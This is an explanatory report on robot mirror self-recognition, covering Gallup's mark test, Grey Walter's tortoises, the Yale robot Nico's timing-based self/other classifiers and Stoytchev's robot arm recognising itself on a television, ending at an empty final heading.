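# Robot mirror self-recognition experiments and what they show

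## The mark test and the signals a mirror gives

Mirror self-recognition is the ability to take a reflection for an image of oneself. Psychologists have studied it in apes, monkeys and small children since about 1970, mostly with the mark test. An experimenter secretly puts a mark where the subject can see it only in a mirror, and the subject passes by touching the mark on its own body. Since the early 2000s, engineers have run similar experiments with robots. Some of these robots classify their own reflection as "self", others reach for a mark on their own face, and in one experiment a robot deduced a fact about itself from hearing its own voice. Several of the builders made more modest claims about their robots than the press did.

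### Dye on a chimpanzee, rouge on a child

The American psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the mark test in *Chimpanzees* (1970), a two-page report in *Science*, and described the procedure at greater length in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977). He put wild-born, preadolescent chimpanzees one at a time in a small cage in an otherwise empty room, and gave each a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they bobbed, called and made threats, as they would toward a strange chimpanzee. After two or three days this behaviour began to fade, and they started using the mirror to groom parts of the body they could not otherwise see, pick food from between their teeth and make faces.

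Gallup already took this as recognition, but he expected other scientists to doubt his interpretation. So after the tenth day he anaesthetised each chimpanzee, removed the mirror, and painted a bright red dye on the upper part of one eyebrow ridge and the top half of the opposite ear. He had tested the dye on his own skin to make sure it had no feel or smell. After the chimpanzees woke, he counted how often they touched the marked spots, first without the mirror and then with it. Touches rose more than 25-fold when the mirror was back. Some chimpanzees also inspected and sniffed the fingers that had touched the dye.

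Gallup ran the same marking procedure on comparable chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. None of them touched the marks, and they treated the reflection as another animal, so the first group must have learned something during its ten days with a mirror. Macaques of three species showed no such learning in up to 21 days, and one crab-eating macaque still failed after more than 2,400 hours. The 1970 report described the chimpanzee result as "the first experimental demonstration of a self-concept in a subhuman form". Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror* quotes that line and includes Gallup's recollection that the result was too obvious to need statistics.

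In 1994 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes disagreed, proposing that the chimpanzees were still drowsy during the count without the mirror and touched their faces more later simply because the drug was wearing off. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito replied in *The Mirror Test* that most experimenters wait for full recovery, sometimes for more than a day, and that chimpanzees marked without any anaesthetic also pass. They cited a 1997 experiment by Povinelli and colleagues, in which chimpanzees touched the marked brow and ear but almost never the unmarked ones. Gallup was defending his own test, but that last result is hard to explain as general fidgeting.

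In *Mirror self-image reactions before age two*, Amsterdam (1972) used a gentler test with children. The mother secretly put a spot of rouge beside her child's nose, and the child then faced a mirror. According to Bard, Todd and colleagues (2006), in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants*, Amsterdam and Gallup worked independently, and their procedures led to two separate research traditions. Their criteria differ in ways that matter for robots. According to Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Robot in the mirror*, Amsterdam accepted touching the rouge, turning the head to look at the nose, saying one's own name or pointing to oneself, whereas Gallup required either more touches with the mirror than without it or a shift from social to self-directed behaviour over the days of exposure.

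Children begin to pass the mark test during their second year, but a failure is harder to interpret than a pass. When Broesch and colleagues (2010) gave the test in several countries, most Canadian and American children responded to the mark on themselves, while a much smaller share did so at rural sites outside the West. The rural children who didn't respond probably noticed the mark and left it alone. It seems unlikely that they lacked a sense of self.

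### What a reflection offers

Appearance is the obvious cue for recognising oneself in a mirror, but to use it, a subject must already have some idea of what its own face looks like. It may need to recognise itself in a mirror before it can form that idea. A robot's designer can avoid this circularity by supplying pictures of the robot, but the robot still cannot use appearance to tell itself apart from another robot of the same model.

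A robot can use timing to pick out its own reflection without a picture of itself. Suppose that its camera registers movement half a second after it commands its arm to move. This motor-to-vision delay is the time the motors take to start plus the time the camera and software take to detect the movement, and it stays roughly constant from one command to the next. If the robot faces a mirror with a person also in view and issues commands at irregular moments, one patch of the image will start to move half a second after every command, while the other will move whenever the person does. If an unrelated patch had a one-in-ten chance of starting at the right moment by luck, it would match six commands in a row only once in a million tries. A handful of movements is therefore enough to identify the robot's own image, and the program needs no information about what a mirror is.

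The robot cannot use timing to tell its arm from the arm's reflection, because light's trip to the mirror and back adds no measurable delay. A stick in the robot's hand or the arm's shadow would match the timing of its commands just as well. If the commands came at a steady beat, a person waving to the same beat could match them too.

The direction of movement removes some of these confusions. A robot that raises its right arm in front of a mirror sees an arm go up on the right side of the image. If a person facing the robot raises their right arm, the movement appears on the robot's left. The robot can also check how far the image moves. These are all forms of contingency, the dependence of what an agent senses on what it does, in timing, direction or extent. Contingency detection sorts what the agent sees into self-caused and not self-caused by how well it matches the agent's own actions.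 Gallup observed that a reflection, unlike a real companion, never initiates anything.

A mirror also provides information about position. In a flat mirror, an object appears as far behind the glass as it is in front of it, so anyone who has learned this rule can use a reflection to work out where things really are. The rule applies to a cup as well as to one's own hand, and using it doesn't require knowing which reflection is one's own.

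The mark test uses the last cue. A red patch on a face stands out only to an observer who expects the face to look a certain way. Hoffmann and colleagues built a robot that uses such an expectation to find a mark. The robot learned a model that predicts how its face looks, and the mark showed up as prediction error, the difference between the predicted image and the camera image.

### Three tasks under one name

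Accounts of robots "passing the mirror test" often treat three tasks of very different difficulty as one. The easiest is labeling a reflection. In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) had a humanoid robot classify its mirror image as "self" by matching its motor activity to the motion its camera detected. They used no mark, and the robot did not have to use the label.

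Using a mirror to locate things is a separate skill from recognising oneself in it. A monkey that sees food in a mirror can learn to turn round and take the real food, but according to Gallup, the same kinds of monkey continue to treat their own reflection as a stranger. A robot that uses a mirror to locate an object, or even its own hand, has therefore not shown that it recognises itself.

Touching a mark requires much more. The subject has to connect the image with its own body, notice that something about the face is wrong, match the mark's place in the mirror to a place on its own head, and guide a hand to a spot it cannot see directly. Hoffmann and colleagues consider it unlikely that infants or animals work out the spot from the geometry of the mirror. They suggest that the subject places the mark relative to landmarks such as the nose and mouth, much as one locates an itch, though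 how the brain does this is still unknown. The subject must also want to touch the mark. A lack of motivation does not seem to explain why monkeys fail, since those that ignore a mark on the face will touch one on the wrist or belly, which they can see without a mirror.

An animal can also touch the mark without recognising itself. It might take the reflection for a stranger with a dirty forehead and check its own. Experimenters can also train the response. In 1981 Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons at length to peck at marks on their bodies that they could see only in a mirror. Gallup and colleagues dismissed the result, saying it was like teaching people the answers to an IQ test and then admiring their scores. They also pointed out that the pigeons never preened themselves in front of the mirror, as animals that recognised themselves should have done.

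This objection applies with more force to robots. An engineer can program a robot to reach for a red patch on its face, and the touch is then mainly evidence of good engineering, rather than of something unobserved, as it was in the chimpanzee. It is still worth asking which steps each robot learned and which its builders supplied.

### From detecting a match to having a self

Self-detection, the least demanding of the abilities discussed here, means classifying a moving feature as part of one's own body, without any fuller representation of that body. Self-recognition means recognizing an image as oneself, which requires a richer representation. The boundary between the two may not be sharp. Bahrick, Moss and Fadil (1996), in *Development of Visual Self-Recognition in Infancy*, note that some researchers think perceptual and conceptual self-knowledge differ only in degree.

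Self-awareness means having oneself as an object of thought, though definitions vary. Gallup and colleagues describe its simplest form as "the ability to become the object of your own attention", and they argue that an animal without a prior sense of self could not work out whose reflection it was looking at. Others dispute this and favor simpler explanations, based on matching felt movement to seen movement. Phenomenal consciousness is a separate matter from what a system can do. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system. In 1977 Gallup made a related distinction between having an experience and being aware of having it, and he designed his test with that awareness in mind. Whether a robot has experiences at all is at least as doubtful as whether it is aware of them, and counting how often it touches a mark does not directly address that question.

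A machine's success at contingency detection and self-detection does not establish that it is self-aware. Contingency detection compares a record of commands with a record of observed movements and returns a number, which a spreadsheet could calculate afterwards. Self-detection adds a threshold and a label. The word "self" in the output is the programmer's name for a category, and the program would run the same way if the category were named "B". This doesn't rule out self-awareness in robots, but evidence for it would have to come from something other than the label.

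### Grey Walter's tortoises

The first machine to attract a claim of this sort predates the mark test. W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, built two small wheeled robots called Elmer and Elsie and showed them to the press in December 1949. Holland used papers in the institute's archive to explain how they worked in *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003). Each "tortoise" had a photocell, two motors and two vacuum tubes. In the dark, a steering motor kept turning the front wheel, and the photocell with it, so that the machine scanned the room as it crept along. A moderate light stopped the steering motor and sent the tortoise towards the light at full speed.

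Walter had wired a small lamp to the tortoise's steering motor to show when the motor was running. When the tortoise faced a mirror, the lamp's reflection reached the photocell, which stopped the motor and so put out the lamp. Without the light, the motor started again and the lamp came back on. As this cycle repeated, the tortoise flickered and jigged in front of the mirror. In a 1954 talk, which the website Cyberneticzoo quotes in *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance*, Walter admitted that the behaviour had surprised him and that he should have predicted it.

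In a *Scientific American* article of 1950, Walter said that if an animal behaved like this, biologists "would be justified in attributing to it a capacity for self-recognition". In his book *The Living Brain* (1953), he compared the tortoise to "a clumsy Narcissus" and wrote that the same behaviour in an animal might count, "on a purely empirical basis", as evidence of some self-awareness. Both statements are conditional and concern what an observer could infer from behaviour alone, whereas Walter knew exactly which relay produced the behaviour. He still called the flicker one of the "self- and mutual-recognition modes" in *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, an appendix to the book. Mutual recognition refers to two tortoises meeting face to face, when each put out the light that was attracting the other.

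Walter himself reported that a white surface set off the flicker as well as a mirror did. The tortoise was therefore responding to its own reflected light, regardless of what image the surface formed.

The physical evidence is also thin. The best-known photograph of the "mirror dance" shows the track of a candle Walter had fixed to Elsie's back. Holland pointed out that the candle and its reflection were far brighter than the lamp, and thought the track looked more like that of a robot approaching a light, bumping into the mirror and backing off. According to the Cyberneticzoo page, its writer heard in passing, on a visit to a Bristol laboratory in 2009, that replica tortoises had not satisfactorily reproduced the behaviour.

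A typescript in the institute's archive, which may be Walter's own, contains a hypothesis based on the dance, that "recognition of self may depend upon perception of one's effect upon the environment". The tortoise could not test this. Its lamp affected what its photocell received, but nothing in the circuit compared the two, so the people watching made any distinction between self and other.

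## Nico learns which moving arm is its own (Yale, 2004 to 2007)

A group at Yale University led by the computer scientist Brian Scassellati wrote a program that compared what a humanoid robot did with what it sensed. Walter's tortoise, built half a century earlier, had no circuit for this comparison. The robot, Nico, had cameras for eyes and a head, a torso and one arm in the proportions of a one-year-old child. The group wanted Nico to find its arm in the camera image without being given a picture of the arm or a geometric model of its joints.

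Michel, Gold and Scassellati described the first version in *Motion-Based Robotic Self-Recognition* (2004). That version relied on timing alone, and a person with quick hands could fool it. In 2007 Gold and Scassellati published a second version, which combined evidence from many video frames and was much harder to fool.

### Learning the delay

The 2004 program first measured the delay between a command to Nico's motors and the first movement seen through the camera. For each measurement, it picked an arm pose at random, sent the command and recorded the time. It then subtracted each camera frame from the one before, and treated any patch of pixels that had changed enough as movement. From a series of these measurements, it worked out a window of expected delays. It then labelled as "self" any movement that started within that window after a motor command.

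*Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*, a workshop paper by Gold and Scassellati (2005), described the window more fully. Here the delay averaged about 600 milliseconds, and individual measurements spread over almost 400 milliseconds. Camera noise sometimes looked like movement, which made the measured delay far too short. The camera could also miss a slight turn of the wrist until late in the movement, which made the measured delay too long. The program therefore kept only the middle 95% of its measurements, although this caused it to mislabel some subtle movements later. After about 20 measurements, or two minutes, the window hardly changed.

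Much of this delay came from the robot's hardware and software. The vision program processed only 15 frames a second, and each frame passed through several stages before the program registered a movement. A faster camera or a different motor would have changed the delay, which is a good reason to have the robot learn it. Gold and Scassellati warned against applying intuitions about human perception to a system this slow and variable.

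The builders also made the learning easier. They had Nico practise alone, so nearly every movement it saw was its own. They limited the joints to angles that kept the arm in view, and they did not deal with head movements, which make the whole image shift at once. The program learned the limits of a time window, but the programmers supplied the idea that such a window separates self from other.

### A fast hand could fool it

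The more informative test of the program is whether it rejects someone else's movements, because a program that labelled everything "self" would never miss the robot's own. In 2005, Gold and Scassellati told a volunteer to shake her hand as soon as Nico moved. The program labelled some part of her hand as "self" in 15 of 44 trials, or 34%. Gold and Scassellati considered this moderately good, since the volunteer was trying to cause errors. The time window for "self" movements was almost 400 milliseconds wide, and people can react to a movement in about 250 milliseconds, so a fast response could begin before the window closed. Narrowing the window would exclude more of these responses, but it would also exclude the robot's own movements that were slow to start.

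The 2004 program could have done better with the same window if it had combined evidence from several movements, but it had no way to do so. If each mistake were independent of the last, the hand would pass as the robot's own on five movements in a row less than once in 200 attempts. Stoytchev (2011) pointed out in *Self-detection in robots* that the program labelled pixels and kept no lasting record of which visual features belonged to the robot. Whenever the arm stopped, the program no longer labelled it as "self".

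According to Stoytchev, the 2004 program also identified the movements of Nico's hand in a mirror as the robot's own. Gold and Scassellati showed the same result in a picture in 2005 but gave no count of trials, so it is best read as a demonstration. The program used only timing, and a reflection moves at the same time as the arm, so success was to be expected.

Gold and Scassellati wrote in 2005 that Nico could not pass the mark test given to chimpanzees and infants, because it labelled only the parts of itself that were moving at the time, and a marked face would mostly be still. They hoped to extend the label to the whole body, perhaps by having the program learn the arm's colours first. They then hoped to have it connect seeing a touch in the mirror with feeling one.

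They also planned to use timing to identify objects and other people. In their scheme, an immediate response to an action probably comes from the robot's own body, a somewhat later one from an object it has disturbed, such as a falling ball, and a still later one from another person. They wanted Nico to learn about people by crying and observing who came.

### Self, animate other or inanimate

The 2007 program replaced the window with a comparison of three models. For each object in view, it calculated how well each model fit the object's whole history of movement. In the "inanimate" model, the object moves only by chance, for example because of camera noise or someone dropping it. In the "self" model, the object's movement depends on whether the robot's motors are running. In the "animate other" model, the movement depends on something like motors of the object's own, which the robot cannot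 observe.

The program recorded whether each object it saw was moving or still, about nine times a second. It first removed anything that had not moved since the experiment began, then discarded leftover regions smaller than about 100 pixels as noise. It tracked the remaining regions from frame to frame by their overlap. A region with an area of A pixels counted as moving if at least 4√A of its pixels had changed their label since the previous frame. A 400-pixel region therefore needed at least 80 changed pixels, which is the perimeter of a square with that area.

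Sensors in the joints detected whether the motors were running, and the new program compared the current state of the motors with the current state of the image. This left only a slight lag between the two. The 2004 program had measured the delay from the moment it sent a command, so its delay included the time the motors took to start.

The "self" model needs just two probabilities. One is the chance of seeing the object move when the motors are running, and the other is the chance of seeing it move when they are not. Write M for what the camera shows at a given moment (moving or still) and Φ for the state of the motors (on or off). The likelihood of the "self" model after t observations is the product

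L(self) = P(M₁ | Φ₁) × P(M₂ | Φ₂) × … × P(Mₜ | Φₜ).

With each new observation, the program multiplies the running total by one more number. It doesn't need to store the earlier observations, so the method works in real time. The simpler "inanimate" model has a single probability of random movement, P(r), which doesn't depend on the motors.

The program cannot look up another person's motor state, so it has to infer it. Gold and Scassellati used a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical tool for processes whose underlying state cannot be observed directly. The program tracks the probability that the person is "on". At each step it adjusts this probability for the chance that the person has just started or stopped. It then calculates how probable the latest observation was, averaged over the two possible states, and uses the observation to update the probability that the person is "on".

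The two movement probabilities in this model are exact copies of those in the "self" model, and the chances of starting and stopping come from counts of the robot's own activity. The program therefore treats a person as a version of the robot without the motor record. Gold and Scassellati found this interesting as well as convenient, because a model of the self could serve as a first model of others. But the program copies very little, only the expectation that things tend to keep moving for a while once they start, so a curtain blowing in gusts would fit the "animate other" model about as well as a person would.

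### Where the numbers came from

Gold and Scassellati started each run with all three movement probabilities set to 0.5, a deliberately implausible value that they weighted as if it came from 30 observations. Nico then moved its arm for four minutes, starting a sweep to a random position roughly every five seconds. Each sweep took about a second. There was no mirror, and nobody told the program which object was the arm. This time, students walked past in the hall, and the image included light fixtures that the vision program had failed to remove.

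The program estimated the probabilities by counting. To find the chance of movement while the motors ran, it counted how often objects moved at those times, weighting each object by the current probability that it was "self". It used its current guess about which object was the arm to estimate the probabilities, then used those estimates to improve the guess. At first all objects had similar weights, but the arm moved mostly when the motors ran, so movement soon appeared more likely with the motors on than off. The arm then fit the "self" model better than other objects did and received more weight, which increased the difference between the two estimates.

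After four minutes the values had consistently settled near 0.73 for movement with the motors running, 0.11 for movement with the motors off, and 0.020 for random movement. The first figure is well below 1, probably because the motors take time to reach a speed the camera can detect and because the program often lost track of the arm. Gold and Scassellati were surprised that the program learned successfully despite such poor starting values, because they had expected it to need at least a hint that movement is more likely when the motors are on.

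They fixed the prior probabilities at 0.8 for "inanimate", 0.1 for "self" and 0.1 for "animate other" rather than having the program learn how common each kind of object is. The program multiplies each model's likelihood by its prior, then divides by the sum of the three results to get that model's final probability. The priors mainly prevent hasty labels when an object first appears, and a few seconds of movement outweigh them.

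### One arm that matches and one that does not

An example calculated with the learned values shows how quickly the evidence builds up. Over six observations, lasting about two-thirds of a second, Nico's motors are off, off, on, on, on and off. One object in view moves when the motors are on and stays still when they are off, as the arm's reflection would if the camera caught every frame. The other does the opposite.

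For the matching object, the "self" likelihood contains three factors of 0.73 (motors on, movement seen) and three of 0.89 (motors off, no movement seen):

0.73³ × 0.89³ ≈ 0.27.

For the opposite object, the factors are the chance of no movement with the motors on, 0.27, and the chance of movement with the motors off, 0.11:

0.27³ × 0.11³ ≈ 0.000026.

The "inanimate" model gives both objects the same likelihood, 0.02³ × 0.98³ or about 0.0000075, because each moved in three of the six frames and the timing of the movements doesn't affect the calculation.

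The "animate other" model also requires the probabilities of starting and stopping. A one-second sweep every five seconds, sampled nine times a second, gives roughly 0.03 per sample for starting and 0.1 for stopping. Those values give the following results.

| | Matching object | Opposite object |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, "self" | 0.27 | 0.000026 |
| Likelihood, "animate other" | 0.0055 | 0.0058 |
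| Likelihood, "inanimate" | 0.0000075 | 0.0000075 |
| Final probability, "self" | 98% | 0.4% |
| Final probability, "animate other" | 2% | 98.5% |
| Final probability, "inanimate" | 0.02% | 1% |

The "animate other" model fits both objects about equally well, since it depends only on whether the object moves in runs. The "self" model fits the matching object better because the program has data on when its own motors start. At the third observation, the matching object begins to move. The "self" model had given this movement a probability of 0.73, while the "animate other" model had given it only 0.17, because it put the chance that the unseen agent was "on" at about one in ten. Most of the evidence therefore comes from starts and stops. While everything is still, the two models predict nearly the same thing and the label barely changes, so Nico's arm remained "self" between sweeps, which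 it had not done in 2004.

### Twenty runs with a mirror and a juggler

After the four minutes of learning, Gold and Scassellati froze the values and put a mirror in front of Nico. The program had never processed a reflection, so it had to rely on what it had learned from watching the arm directly. Nico kept making random movements while the program recorded its probabilities for the largest object within the mirror's area.

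The same program then classified a person, Gold himself, for two minutes. He sat and checked his watch, drank from a bottle of water and juggled, so that his activity ranged from almost none to constant. He could not see the robot's classifications. The procedure, including the learning, was repeated from scratch 20 times.

In all 20 runs, the program classified the mirror image as "self" after a single complete movement of the arm, and Gold as "animate other" about as quickly. Both labels lasted, though the probability of "self" dipped slightly at intervals. Gold and Scassellati attributed the dips to the short lag between the motors starting and the camera detecting movement. When the program lost track of the arm and found it again as a "new" object, it soon reclassified the arm correctly.

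Twenty successes out of twenty, each with newly learned values, are strong evidence that the method is reliable under the test conditions. But those conditions were narrow, with one room, one robot and one person, who had helped write the program. None of his varied activities required him to follow the robot's rhythm, whereas the volunteer who fooled the earlier program had done so by moving in response to Nico.

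Gold and Scassellati addressed that harder case in a journal version, *Using probabilistic reasoning over time to self-recognize* (2009). According to Stoytchev, the three-model method was not confused when a person tried to mimic the robot's actions. He gave no figures and did not say how closely the person followed the robot.

The learned values suggest why a mimic would usually fail to pass as "self": a mimic starts and stops later than the arm. Each late frame at the start replaces a factor of 0.73 in the "self" likelihood with 0.27, and each extra frame of movement at the end replaces 0.89 with 0.11. One late frame at each end reduces the likelihood about twentyfold, and three at each end reduce it about ten-thousandfold. Under the same assumptions as in the example above, Nico would classify a mimic who lagged by a third of a second as "animate other" by roughly ten to one after one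 full sweep, and further sweeps would widen the margin.

A mimic who lagged by only a tenth of a second would still be classified as "self". Nobody can react that fast, but Nico moved about every five seconds, so a person might learn to anticipate its movements. The Bayesian method is much better than the window at using small timing errors, but it cannot distinguish a mimic from Nico's own arm if the mimic's timing is perfect.

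### One yes-or-no signal

The program also ignored the direction and distance of movement, recording only whether an object moved. If Nico raised its arm and a person lowered theirs at exactly the same time, the program would have labelled both as "self". Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, criticised an earlier Bayesian method, apparently this one, for needing yes-or-no values for action and perception and a continuous, stable outline of the body. They thought these requirements would make it hard to use outside simple settings.

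Gold and Scassellati had already noted that their equations were more general than their program. In the equations, M could be a full set of joint angles and Φ a path through space, with a more complex probability relating the two. They chose a simpler program, so the experiment did not test whether a program could learn the more complex model as quickly.

Nico could also classify only its arm, not its head or torso, because its vision program could not see anything that had stayed still since the start. Gold and Scassellati suggested that dividing the image by depth instead could join the arm to the rest of the body and give the whole figure one label, but they did not build this. Nico "recognised itself" in the mirror only in the sense that it gave the reflected arm the same label as the real one.

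The program also classed both arms as "self" without representing one as an image of the other, so it could not have used the mirror to guide the real hand. In this report's terms, Nico showed self-detection, which it learned from experience and extended to a reflection.

### What the builders claimed

Gold and Scassellati nevertheless took Nico's ability to pick out its reflection as support for Robert Mitchell's argument that matching felt movement to seen movement is enough to recognise oneself in a mirror. Some psychologists, including Gallup, hold that this recognition requires social understanding, which Nico did not have. Gold and Scassellati suggested that Gallup's mark test might have nothing to do with self-awareness or with understanding other minds, and might only measure how well an organism adapts to a new kind of visual feedback.

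The experiment supports part of this by proving that a system can pick out its own reflection without social understanding. Nico never took the mark test, so the experiment does not prove that a system can pass it without that understanding. Gold and Scassellati acknowledged that, to pass, the robot would still need to learn its normal appearance and to connect a place in the mirror with a place on its body. They did not consider either step "terribly difficult", because the robot could learn its appearance by applying machine learning to the regions labelled "self", and even pigeons could be trained to find dots on their bodies with a mirror.

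The pigeons are weak support because they needed so much training, and an engineer's estimate that a step is easy is weaker evidence than a robot that performs it. Gold and Scassellati thought the hardest human ability to reproduce was probably understanding the mirror image as an illusion or a representation of oneself. They added that nobody knew how much other species understand this.

They also acknowledged that learning speed complicates their comparison, since Nico needed four minutes, whereas children take nearly two years to pass the mark test and adult chimpanzees need a few days with a mirror. If the task required only matching the presence of movement, animals should succeed much sooner. One explanation they offered was that animals learn more complicated models, with more values to estimate. Such a model might include expectations about where one's limbs should appear, which a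 mirror violates, so the animal must be flexible enough to set them aside. This is plausible, but it implies that chimpanzees probably do something different in front of a mirror from what Nico did.

Michel, Gold and Scassellati wrote in 2004 that it would be premature to call such a robot self-aware. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*, Scassellati called the method "this dumb simple algorithm" and explained that self-awareness generally implies an ability to think and reflect about oneself, which Nico lacked. He suggested of the test that "maybe we shouldn't be thinking of this as a high-level, complex thing". He compared his work to that of an ornithologist who builds an aeroplane, which will not explain birds completely but can reveal forces that birds also have to deal with.

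Gold complained to the Yale Daily News, Yale's student newspaper, that "a lot of people try to overstate the abilities of robots' programs". The same article said that Nico identified its movement "in a way that seems similar to that of a self-aware being", a comparison Gold did not make in his quoted remarks. It also suggested that chimpanzees, like Nico, may simply be tracking motion. Nico makes that possibility easier to take seriously, but only experiments with chimpanzees could confirm it.

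In 2005, Gold and Scassellati claimed that Nico could pick out its own moving parts in an ordinary room with other things moving around it, which they considered new. Earlier systems had found a robot's body by assuming that nothing else in view was moving, or that the robot's form stayed constant against a changing background. The alumni magazine later made a broader and less technical claim, calling Nico "the first machine capable of identifying its own reflection".

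## A robot arm finds itself on a television screen

Alexander Stoytchev, a roboticist at Iowa State University, ran a similar timing experiment with an industrial arm, using a live television picture instead of a mirror. He first described the work in his doctoral dissertation, *Robot Tool Behavior* (2007), and published it as a journal paper in 2011. He took the method from the psychologist John Watson, who had proposed that infants find their own bodies by learning the delay between sending a motor command and seeing the movement.

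A camera on a tripod filmed the arm from the side. Stoytchev locked two of the arm's five joints so that it moved only in a vertical plane, at the shoulder, elbow and wrist. He stuck six markers of different colours on the arm, two on each moving segment, and the vision software tracked only these markers.

In each recording, the arm made 500 movements, about one every five seconds. For each movement, the program chose at random which joints to turn and how far. A recording lasted about 45 minutes because that was all the video one DVD could hold. The program analysed the video afterwards.

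### A delay of one second

To find the arm's delay, the program noted each moment when a marker started to move and measured the time since the latest command. It sorted these intervals into bins one video frame (a thirtieth of a second) wide. It discarded every bin with less than half as many entries as the fullest one and averaged the intervals in the rest. Discarding these bins removed most stray movements, because they were spread thinly over many bins. With the arm alone in view, two recordings gave delays of 1.029 and 1.045 seconds. Stoytchev attributed the long delay to the arm's slow controller.

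The program also needed a tolerance, because the delay before a movement appears varies. Stoytchev could not reliably set it from the spread of the measured delays, because stray movements made the spread too wide and discarding them made it too narrow. He instead used Weber's law, a finding from experimental psychology that the smallest difference an animal can notice is proportional to the quantity it is judging. Estimates of this proportion for animals judging time range from 10% to 30%, and he chose 25%.

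Stoytchev then fixed the delay at 1.035 seconds for all the classification tests. A movement counted as contingent if it began between 0.776 and 1.294 seconds after the latest command. This window of more than half a second is wider than the one a volunteer had exploited at Yale with quick hand movements. Stoytchev's program relied on repetition to compensate for the wide window.

### Two indices for each marker

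For each marker, the program kept running totals of the commands issued, the marker's movements, and the movements that began inside the window. It used these totals to calculate two ratios.

- Sufficiency is the number of contingent movements divided by the number of commands. It measures how often the marker moves within the expected time after a command.
- Necessity is the number of contingent movements divided by all the marker's movements. It measures how often a command came within the expected time before the marker moved.

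Stoytchev defined the indices this way in words but swapped their names in his formulas and tables, so his "sufficiency" column holds the values for necessity. Watson's own account, in *Contingency and Its 2 Indexes Within Conditional-Probability Analysis* (1997), makes them easier to tell apart because one index is measured forward in time from the action and the other backward from the outcome.

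The program labelled a marker "self" only if both indices exceeded 0.75, a threshold Stoytchev chose from experience with the robot. An invented example shows why the program needed both. The arm receives ten commands in 50 seconds while a toy on the table twitches twice a second. A cup stands against the arm, which nudges it at the start of two of the ten movements.

| Marker on | Commands | Movements | Contingent movements | Sufficiency | Necessity | Label |
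|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm's wrist | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | "self" |
| The twitching toy | 10 | 100 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 | "other" |
| The cup | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | "other" |

The toy twitches so often that one of its movements always falls inside the window, and a program that used only sufficiency would mistake the toy for part of the arm. The cup moves only when the arm pushes it, so a program that used only necessity would make the same mistake about the cup.

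Sufficiency was a problem on the real arm because most commands moved only some of the joints. Three joints can move in seven combinations, and the shoulder markers move in only four of them. Their sufficiency could be no higher than about 0.57, so the program would have labelled the robot's own shoulder "other". Stoytchev had the program calculate sufficiency separately for each combination and accept a marker that passed 0.75 on at least one. This fixed the problem but made the test more lenient, because an outside object that one kind of movement reliably pushed could now pass as "self".

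### A wall, a second arm and a mimic

Stoytchev tested the program on increasingly crowded scenes. He put six more markers on the wall behind the arm, and then added a second arm. He had only one robot, so he made the second arm by flipping part of another recording and pasting it beside the first. The two arms moved independently in one version, and in another the second arm copied the first with a lag of 20 frames, about two-thirds of a second.

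| Scene | Estimated delay | Lowest index, own markers | Highest index, other markers | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm alone | 1.029 s and 1.045 s | above 0.75 | none in view | 0 of 6 |
| Markers on the wall | 1.036 s | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0 of 12 |
| Second arm, independent | 1.029 s | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0 of 12 |
| Second arm, copying | 1.364 s | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0 of 12 |

The wall markers did not move, but the arm sometimes partly covered one, and the vision software then registered it as moving. These false movements occurred at random times and did no harm.

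The labels were all correct, and the gap between the two groups was wide. But the evidence is a little weaker than the table suggests, because Stoytchev reused one recording of the real arm in three of the four scenes, so the arm's correct labels in those scenes are one success counted three times.

Stoytchev's program told the first arm from the independent one even though the second arm was the same robot, with the same delay. The program measured time from the first arm's commands, and the second arm was following other commands. A movement at a random moment in a five-second cycle has about a one-in-ten chance of landing in the window, which matches the necessity scores of 0.10 to 0.12 for the second arm's markers. This result answers an objection to methods of this kind. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) argues that timing will fail to separate two robots of the same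 make because their delays will be nearly identical. The objection would hold only if both robots received their commands at the same moments.

The mimic exposed a weakness in the first stage of the method, where the program learns its delay. The intervals now formed two peaks, one near 1.0 seconds for the real arm and one near 1.7 for the copy, and the program estimated the delay at 1.364 seconds, which matched neither. A window around that figure would run from 1.02 to 1.70 seconds and miss roughly half of the real arm's movements. The robot would probably have labelled its own body "other".

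Stoytchev could have programmed the robot to choose the earlier peak. He didn't, partly because animals trained on two delays also learn the average, and partly because nobody is mimicked constantly in real life. The second reason is fair, but it means the robot has to learn its delay when nothing nearby is constantly copying its movements.

Once the delay was fixed at 1.035 seconds, the mimic was the easiest case of all, because its constant lag put almost every movement outside the window. A person who reacted to the arm in a quarter of a second would appear to start moving 1.285 seconds after the command, just inside the limit. Reaction times vary, so perhaps half of that person's movements would count, which is too few to reach 0.75 but far more than for this mimic. Gold and Scassellati had tested a human mimic, but Stoytchev did not.

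### The arm on the screen

For the last test, Stoytchev placed a second camera in front of the arm and showed its video live on a large television. The robot's own camera could see both the real arm and the screen, and the program also had to classify the six markers shown on the screen.

At first, half of these failed the necessity test. The second camera covered only part of the arm's range, so markers often left the picture. Those at the wrist end were on screen less than 70% of the time. A marker that came back into view mid-movement probably looked as if it had started moving late. Stoytchev therefore had the program skip any command if a marker was visible in fewer than 80% of the frames between the command and the end of the window.

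With that correction, five of the six television markers were classified as "self". The yellow one reached a necessity of only 0.64, because its colour on the screen was close to the wall's and the software kept losing track of it. Stoytchev (2007), in *Toward Video-Guided Robot Behaviors*, reported three runs of this test, in which only the yellow marker failed. He believed that no robot had detected itself on a television before.

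It is odd to count the five markers as successes and the yellow one as a failure. Stoytchev had defined the task as separating features on the surface of the robot's body from all other features, and a dot on a television is not on the robot's body. By that definition, only the yellow marker was labeled correctly. He evidently wanted "self" to include pictures of the robot, but his program, like Nico's, did not connect the picture with the real arm.

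He supplied that connection in a separate step. The program used the arm's joint angles and a store of 500 poses it had seen earlier to estimate where the real wrist was. It compared this with the position of the wrist marker on the screen to work out how far the picture had shifted, turned and resized the arm. Stoytchev then blanked out the half of the camera image that contained the real arm, and the robot used the television to reach for an object visible only on the screen. This goes beyond labelling, but a robot could steer by the screen in the same way without any idea that the arm in the picture was its own.

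### A label that lasts

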